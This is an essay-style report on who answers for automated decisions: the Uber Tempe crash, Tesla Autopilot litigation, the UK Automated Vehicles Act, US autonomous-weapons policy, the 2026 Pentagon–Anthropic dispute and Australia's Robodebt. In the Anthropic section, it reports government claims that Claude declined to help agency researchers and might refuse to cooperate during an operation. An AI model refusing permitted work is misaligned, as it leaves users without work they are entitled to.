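In the expected-cost formula, the design weighted false alarms heavily relative to misses. There was some reason to worry about sudden braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though not necessarily because the test car had braked needlessly. But pedestrians, who had no say in the setting, bore much of the harm from a miss.

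The car was also, in some respects, less able to avoid a collision than the ordinary Volvo it was built from. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could stay on.

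Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. It argued that a new tablet had made recording simpler. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of protection. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators.

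Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

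The legal consequences were more one-sided. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and in 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). A court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

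Observers disagree on the car's level. The law journal classifies it as level 3, while the NTSB treats Uber's intent as level 4, at which the person has no duties. A news report carried by LAist called it "fully autonomous". Vasquez's duties were closest to those of a level 2 driver, since she had to watch constantly and step in without being asked.

### Does "moral crumple zone" fit?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to fly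 manually in confusing conditions, but much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

Much about the Tempe case fits the term. The only person convicted was the one with the least influence over the design. Uber had decided how the car braked, how many people it carried and how often anyone checked on them. It also knew that operators broke the rules, having caught 18 of them using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. But its supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, usually only after someone reported a problem.

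Elish's term applies to people with limited control, but Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road. She also broke a rule she could have followed. According to Fox News, her lawyers claimed she was looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show played. If so, her employer's app may have distracted her, but she was still not watching the road. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable system less carefully. However, it also describes one earlier glance of 26.5 seconds as deliberate. Complacency could explain why her attention drifted, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a television show from the start of the trip.

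Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame but probably bore more than her share. The term would fit better if she had watched the road as instructed and still reacted too late. An experiment by Volvo researchers suggests that drivers can react too late even when they are looking straight at the hazard.

### What supervising drivers do on a test track

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars, reports three experiments in which 106 people drove on a test track with automation that needed supervision. After about 30 minutes without trouble, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers who had supervised a highly reliable version, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

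Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told some drivers about the system's limits, but neither measure prevented these collisions. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. A test track may exaggerate the effect, since participants could assume that nobody would let them come to harm, and a single surprise cannot show how often drivers fail on real roads. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a driver who is watching is ready to act.

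Linda Pipkorn and colleagues (2021) later analysed the same 76 drivers and found that requiring hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. All the drivers who crashed had reported high trust in the automation. This is awkward for manufacturers, because a good safety record gives drivers a reason to trust the car.

Researchers have also studied the level 3 driver, who gets a request before she has to act. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a review of 129 experiments on how quickly such drivers take over. The review found that people took longer when holding a device, which is what many would want to do with their free time. But the paper also points out that motivated drivers supervising a car sometimes understand the traffic better, because they have more attention to spare when the car steers.

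One alternative is for driver and car to steer together. In haptic shared control, the wheel pushes gently towards the software's planned path, while the driver keeps her hands on it and can push back. One of the three researchers argues that this keeps people involved and helps them catch the software's mistakes, while another thinks it is safer for one party to drive at a time. They eventually agree that steering together works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns in simple ones.

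### How people divide blame between driver and car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants hypothetical cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. The researchers varied whether each driver was a person or a machine and which of them made a mistake that killed a pedestrian. Participants then rated how much blame each driver deserved.

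When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash resembles the second situation, since the software failed to respond correctly and the operator failed to correct it. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient on faulty software, and suggested that national laws should set the standards instead.

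In a study by Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022), participants recognised that partial automation made a driver less able to avoid a crash but still blamed her most. Peng Liu and Yong Du, however, found that people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equivalent crash caused by the human driver when the two shared the driving. The bias against drivers may therefore depend on whether both parties err and on how the researchers describe the crash. These studies show that public opinion is an unreliable guide to what a driver could have prevented, but they cannot establish who ought to take the blame.

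### A Florida jury and a British statute

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

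The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had oversold what it could do. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he had accepted responsibility. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has said it will appeal.

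The verdict shows that a jury can blame both the driver and the design, which Awad and colleagues' results might lead one to doubt, although one case cannot refute a general tendency. Leaving the matter to juries still has drawbacks. The decision came more than six years after the crash, and until then drivers had no reliable way to know how much of the risk was theirs. Another jury might also divide the fault differently.

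The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of this in advance. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how the car drives, a role the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the authorised feature is on, she cannot be prosecuted for offences arising from how the car drives. If the car speeds through a red light, the regulator can investigate the company, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

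She still has duties, such as keeping the car insured and making sure child passengers wear seat belts. She must also take over when the car issues a "transition demand", and her immunity ends when the time allowed for this runs out. The Act keeps the level 3 duty to respond but removes the duty to supervise. The company could not escape its responsibilities by telling her to watch the road, because a car that needs monitoring fails the legal test for self-driving.

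For the same reason, the immunity would not have helped McGee. Autopilot needs constant supervision, so a British driver using it remains responsible for the driving. The Act restricts marketing that might make people think such a car can drive itself, which addresses part of the plaintiffs' complaint about Tesla. But it deals with supervised cars mostly by excluding them from its protections. Much of the Act depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

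The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. A car could therefore reduce the total number of deaths and still fall short of the standard.

### The argument that partial automation saves lives

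Manufacturers' strongest reply to their critics is that if partial automation prevents more deaths than its misuse causes, withholding it would lead to more deaths, even though some drivers will watch films while using it. People drive badly, and software does not get tired or angry. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that a company which believes its technology reduces deaths is morally obliged to deploy it, even if it will be sued and blamed. Communications of the ACM quotes a narrower claim that Tesla made after one fatal crash, that drivers who use Autopilot properly and attentively are safer than those who drive without assistance.

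For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas without it. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the software. The right baseline would be similar drivers on similar roads, in cars with automatic emergency braking but no automated steering.

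Better comparisons give less support to partial automation. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those that ordinary crash-avoidance features already prevent. A 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which pools data from manufacturers and the US government, found that one of those features, automatic emergency braking, cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. Automatic emergency braking works while the driver keeps driving, so a manufacturer can offer much of the safety benefit without asking the driver to supervise an automated system.

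The safety evidence for Waymo's driverless taxis is stronger. The company's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. But nobody in a Waymo taxi has to supervise it, so these results do not show that partly automated cars are safe.

Anyone who argues that partial automation saves lives must also count the harm from misuse. In 2024, the US road safety regulator linked at least 13 fatal Tesla crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, and said that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged. That number isn't enough to tell whether Autopilot saves lives overall, because nobody can count the crashes it prevented in the same way. Even if it does save lives overall, Tesla might have achieved most of the benefit with fewer deaths, for instance by limiting Autopilot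 to suitable roads. People would also still have to decide who should answer for the deaths that remained.

### Testing a level against values before road use

Some of these problems show up in diagrams of a car's design. Lintern and Zhang started from the three benefits that people most often expect from automated cars, according to a review of more than 40 surveys: safety, productivity while travelling and efficient journeys. They then drew diagrams linking each part of a car to the functions it performs, and each function to the values it supports. For example, a map provides route information, which helps the user plan a more efficient journey. If no chain of links connects the car's parts to a value, the design cannot deliver that value.

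The analysis covered levels 0, 2 and 4. Level 2 did not support productivity, because a driver who has to supervise the car cannot safely do other work. It supported efficiency no better than manual driving, and its effect on safety was uncertain. The analysis also found that the automation could stop helping when drivers most needed it. For example, snow can hide the lane markings that the software follows and make the road slippery, so a driver who has lost touch with how the car handles must suddenly take control.

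Level 4 initially appeared to support all three values. Lintern and Zhang then compared the diagram with two real crashes of level 4 test vehicles, including the one in Tempe, and reclassified its support for safety as questionable. The method requires few resources and can show that a promised benefit is false before anyone drives the car, but it cannot estimate how often a failure will happen. Lintern and Zhang relied partly on their own experience as drivers and examined only six crashes across the two levels. The three values also do not include accountability, and they cover a pedestrian's interests only as part of safety.

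Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, propose choosing a level by its effect on people's freedom to govern their own lives. Engineers usually start with a level and ask what is left for the driver to decide. Santoni de Sio and Fossa start with the choices worth protecting and ask which kind of automation would serve them. They distinguish three forms of autonomy:

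- **Control over driving decisions.** A driver may want to decide how much room to give a cyclist, or to avoid a road for the sake of privacy. This favours conditional automation, which they describe as sharing control with the driver.
- **Freedom to pursue a good life.** A blind person gains little from a car that she has to supervise, but a fully automated one could let her travel alone to work or to see friends. This favours high or full automation.
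- **A say in transport policy.** The public should be able to influence which kinds of automation companies develop, for whom, and whether a place needs them at all.

The first two can conflict, and no SAE level fully satisfies both. Conditional automation may also protect driving decisions less than Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest, since a level 3 car does all the driving while the feature is on. They hope new designs will reduce the conflict, and they leave the remaining trade-offs to democratic decision. Deciding democratically is reasonable because someone who loves driving and someone who cannot drive have different things to lose, but it gives a designer no rule for weighing their losses against each other.

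A public decision also needs a procedure, which Arizona lacked when Uber was testing there. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to apply before testing and explain how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that a group of experts assess each plan before the state grants a permit. Those experts could have asked Uber why it had removed the second operator and who would notice if the remaining one stopped watching the road.

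## Autonomous weapons and the requirement of human judgement

Supporters of automated cars usually argue that the person or the machine should drive, whichever is safer. Many people reject the equivalent argument for weapons and hold that a person should make the decision to kill even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Their opponents reply that this principle could lead to civilian deaths. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and the United States has had a written policy on them since 2012.

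### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- An **autonomous** weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised** autonomous system can do the same, but an operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
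- A **semi-autonomous** system attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets, and time the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

The directive bans none of these. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify such points, and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2012 version had left the same gap. US diplomats defended the vagueness at UN talks in 2018, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That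 is a fair reason not to set a single level, but it doesn't explain why the directive gives no examples or minimum.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they become available for operational use. At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. At the second review, they check operator training and the results of tests under realistic conditions, and confirm that the legal review is complete.

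Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, and neither do supervised systems that attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind the CIA, the police or border forces.

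The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This requires another value judgement. In terms of the expected-cost formula, somebody must decide how many mistaken attacks a successful mission is worth, and the directive does not set a number. Outsiders cannot easily find out what the reviewers accepted, because Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons have gone through review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

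Evidence on whether military projects follow the department's related guidelines for responsible AI is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines and that some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

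On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, so the department may already have replaced the 2023 text.

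### One ship, several levels of automation

The Aegis combat system, which the US Navy uses to defend ships against aircraft and missiles, shows why a weapon may not have a single level of automation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 directive, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018):

| Mode | What the crew does | What Aegis does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Directs the engagement | Supplies information and carries out commands |
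| Semi-Auto | Decides whether to fire | Works out how to hit the target |
| Auto SM | Takes a positive action before firing | Automates more of the remaining steps |
| Auto-Special | Watches, and can stop an engagement | Fires at any threat that matches preset rules |

P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists different modes, ending with a "casualty" mode for defending a ship when the crew cannot. In both accounts, the same equipment can either require a person's approval before firing or fire without it. In Scharre's version, the person is in the loop until the crew selects Auto-Special, and on the loop after that.

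The case for Auto-Special is strongest when several fast missiles approach at once. A missile that skims the sea may hit less than a minute after it appears over the horizon, and the ship could be sunk if Aegis had to wait for approval. People still exercise judgement, but mostly in advance. The captain approves rules about the speed, height and direction of the objects Aegis may attack, and decides when to activate the rules. Since the ship has a crew and the targets are missiles, this use appears to fit the directive's exemption from senior review. The same rules would be much more dangerous near a busy civilian air route.

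### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Arkin argued that soldiers often fail to meet these standards because they are frightened, angry or vengeful. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants or needlessly damaging their property.

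A robot does not get angry or need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until it was more certain of its target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke rules encoded in advance. He thought robots might eventually do better than soldiers in narrow missions, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

The destruction of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 partly supports his argument. The crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. But this doesn't show that Aegis would have made the right decision alone. Measuring an aircraft's altitude is also easier than judging whether a man with a rifle is trying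 to surrender.

Proportionality is harder still, because no sensor can measure how many civilian deaths would be excessive for the sake of destroying a bridge. Programmers would have to encode somebody's answer or train the machine on past decisions. The human baseline Arkin chooses also matters, because a robot might do better than a terrified soldier at a checkpoint but worse than a calm operator who sees the same sensor data from a safe distance.

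### Who answers for the deaths?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that highly autonomous weapons would create what writers now call a responsibility gap:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for an attack they could not predict, particularly if they warned the army of the risk.
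3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it if the weapon chose a target that she could neither predict nor control.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for such deaths, so using the weapon is wrong.

The third step is the most doubtful. A commander who releases a weapon she knows is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk, and we can blame her for the choice even if she could not foresee the particular victim. The directive similarly requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law. This reasoning applies to reckless commanders, but it applies less well to a commander who takes every reasonable precaution and still kills a family because of a hidden fault.

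Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Victims would then have someone to hold to account. But that person could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for actions they had little control over, unless they had the power to refuse deployment and enough information to judge when they should. Sparrow might reply that a person doesn't deserve blame just because they volunteered to take it.

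### Does death by machine violate dignity?

A reliable machine and a clear chain of responsibility could, in principle, resolve the issues Arkin and Sparrow raise, but the dignity argument would still apply. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in a 2013 report whether machines should ever decide to kill people, even if they could comply with the law. He recommended that states suspend work on such weapons while they considered the question.

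His argument starts from the premise that taking a life is so serious that someone must consider whether it is justified in each case. A machine can calculate, but it does not understand what death means to the person it kills, and it cannot show mercy. If it decides alone, nobody has considered the victim as a person. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from the right not to be killed arbitrarily. He argued that a human has a duty to make an informed decision before using lethal force and cannot hand that duty to an automated process.

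One reply is that ordinary weapons often fail the same test. A gunner who shells a trench has probably not considered each person in it. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody at least decided to attack that trench, but this answer weakens their claim that dignity requires attention to every individual.

A more serious reply is that avoidable deaths violate dignity too. Suppose soldiers storming a town would kill a hundred civilians by mistake and machines would kill ten. An army that insists on human decisions then accepts ninety more deaths, and the people killed might reasonably have preferred the machines. Someone who treats dignity as a right can reply that it limits what an army may do to people, however many die. But most people would abandon an absolute limit if the difference in deaths were large enough.

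The dispute is easier to follow with the factual and moral premises set apart:

| Argument | Empirical premises | Normative premises |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin | Machines could break the laws of war less often than soldiers | Better compliance is enough to justify letting a machine decide |
| Sparrow | Nobody can adequately predict or control some autonomous weapons | Fair blame requires control, and a just war requires someone to blame |
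| Heyns and Asaro | Machines cannot understand the value of a life | A person must make the decision to kill |
| The reply from avoidable deaths | Requiring human decisions would cause more deaths | Preventing those deaths matters more than who decides |

The claim about what machines understand is partly philosophical, so experiments alone may not settle it. Arkin's empirical claim is at least partly easier to test, because an army could give soldiers and machines the same simulated missions and count the mistakes. However, people in an exercise do not fear for their lives, and actors do not behave exactly like frightened civilians. Until machines make fewer mistakes in such tests under realistic conditions, the hundred-to-ten comparison remains hypothetical. The dignity argument is most persuasive where machines would select individual people to kill, and gives little reason to object to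 a ship's defences shooting down an unmanned missile.

### Meaningful human control and the final click

Campaigners and diplomats often try to avoid choosing between these arguments by asking for "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

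- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If its commander wants to spare civilians, its behaviour should change when civilians arrive.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises that others may justly hold her responsible for it.

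Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Aegis in Auto-Special could meet both if its rules reliably distinguished missiles from airliners and the captain understood the rules she had activated.

A hypothetical targeting system suggests houses to bomb. An operator sees a location and a score, and has ten seconds to approve or reject the strike. The house next door is full of wedding guests, but the system has no data about them and the operator has no time to look. If her commanders would have wanted to spare the guests, the system fails the tracking condition, because the guests' presence has no effect on whether the strike is approved.

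It is less clear whether the system meets the tracing condition. The operator clicked, but she does not know how the software produced the score and could not have found out in ten seconds. The commander who chose the time limit may understand the system well enough to answer for it. If so, the attack traces to him, and disciplining only the operator would be unfair. If he does not understand it either, the system fails both conditions.

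The directive would probably classify this weapon as semi-autonomous, since an operator selects each target. That classification would exempt it from senior review, although the general requirement of "appropriate" judgement would still apply. A weapon with almost no effective human control could therefore face less scrutiny than an autonomous one whose commander had spent weeks setting its limits. Testers could detect this lack of control before deployment by planting errors in a simulated list of targets to see whether operators catch them.

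In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that he was male, even though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, human approval did little to protect people the software had marked by mistake.

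Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account explains well why a click can be worthless, but it leaves difficult decisions to others. Somebody must decide how much control is enough and which reasons are relevant, since a weapon could faithfully track the wishes of a commander who cares little about civilians.

### Anthropic and the US government

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its software suppliers, raised the question of who may set such limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude AI models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In January, the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

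Anthropic asked for two exceptions. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that it did not believe current models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and that it thought using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It also objected to mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights. Unlike the objection to surveillance, which is normative, the objection to weapons is mainly empirical. Better models could in principle remove it, but Heyns's objection would remain.

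The government treated the restrictions as a security risk. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March under two laws. In court, the department said lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic believed would have broken its terms of use.

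The government also argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate it after deploying the government version, and that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals.

In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. But on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law does not require malicious intent and that the department's concerns were reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require such intent.

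Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October, arguing that the department had announced its conclusion before completing the required review. As of 13 November, the challenge was unresolved and the department could still exclude the company's products.

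The courts were deciding whether the government had used its powers lawfully, not whether Claude should control weapons. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not private suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But "any lawful use" offers weak protection where the law is unsettled. US policy permits autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite or waive its own review. A supplier may also know more than its customer about how its model fails. Letting it refuse a use on safety grounds gives it some power over military decisions, but also preserves one of the few outside checks on them.

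### The UN review conference of November 2026

International rules could limit what is lawful. The main talks on such rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant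 achievement" and said a binding agreement remained possible.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The committee's vote, unlike the Geneva talks, did not need consensus, which helps explain why such broad support did not produce a treaty mandate in Geneva.

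The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address much of Sparrow's concern about responsibility. The ban on targeting people goes further, because it would apply even to a machine that had proved more careful than soldiers.

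## Australia's Robodebt and the removal of the human officer

Governments can remove people from ordinary administrative decisions with much less debate than they devote to whether a person must approve a missile strike. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to tell hundreds of thousands of people that they had received too much welfare and had to repay the excess. Many of them owed nothing. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, replaced checks by trained officers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened and, in its overview, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

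### The work that officers used to do

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the department, employers reported annual pay to the tax office, and the department compared the two. A discrepancy did not prove that a recipient had been overpaid, because earnings could be irregular and pay periods often did not match the department's fortnights.

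Before Robodebt, a discrepancy only started an investigation. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The Royal Commission described how Robodebt changed each step:

| Step | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tax and welfare records | The department's computers | The department's computers |
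| Number of cases | About 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year | 20,000 notices a week from September 2016 |
| Finding payslips or employer records | The officer | The recipient |
| Proving the point | The department looked for evidence of a debt | The recipient had to show there was none |
| If the recipient did not reply | The officer could ask the employer | The system averaged the annual pay and raised a debt |

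The department now contacted about as many people in a week as it had reviewed in a year, and its reviews covered several years instead of one. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

The idea dates from a March 2014 departmental paper quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Under that plan, a recipient who got a notice could telephone the department or "do nothing", in which case the department would apply the tax data. This resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale, at which a machine acts unless a person objects in time.

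### How averaging produced false debts

If a recipient did not explain the discrepancy, or simply confirmed the tax office's figure, the system divided the annual pay evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, a method called income averaging. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150 that the recipient earns. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and properly draws $500 a fortnight for the other 13. She owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, so the system assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight:

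benefit reduction per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425

asserted debt = $425 × 13 = $5,525

The department could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $6,077.50.

Suppose a colleague with the same job drew the benefit only during the 13 fortnights when she was working, and hid her wages. She was entitled to nothing while earning $2,000 a fortnight, so she owes $500 × 13 = $6,500. The system would bill her $5,525, the same as the honest worker, because averaging discards the dates when the wages were earned.

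The result would have been correct if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job and the pay had been steady. But employers only had to specify the financial year, and many people on benefits work irregular hours.

Robodebt did not require machine learning. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions existed before AI and can consist of a fixed formula. Robodebt had ordinary software faults, such as counting the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But fixing them would not have helped the shop worker, whose $5,525 debt came from correct arithmetic. A model that predicts welfare fraud would not have made averaging a lawful way to calculate what she owed, either.

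According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, welfare agencies had also used averaging for more than 30 years, apparently with few complaints. Experienced officers investigated first and averaged only when they could not find fortnightly details. Under Robodebt, the system averaged without that investigation. The main faults were therefore that the law did not allow the department to establish a debt this way, and that the department had removed the officer who might have noticed that the shop worker had lost her job.

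### The assumptions behind the design

Senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to the Royal Commission. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The savings figure did not count the hours recipients spent looking for payslips or the distress of receiving a demand for thousands of dollars. By this measure, a false debt was as much of a success as a real one if the recipient paid it. Economic allocation gives a task to whoever costs less, which favoured moving the work from paid officers to unpaid recipients.

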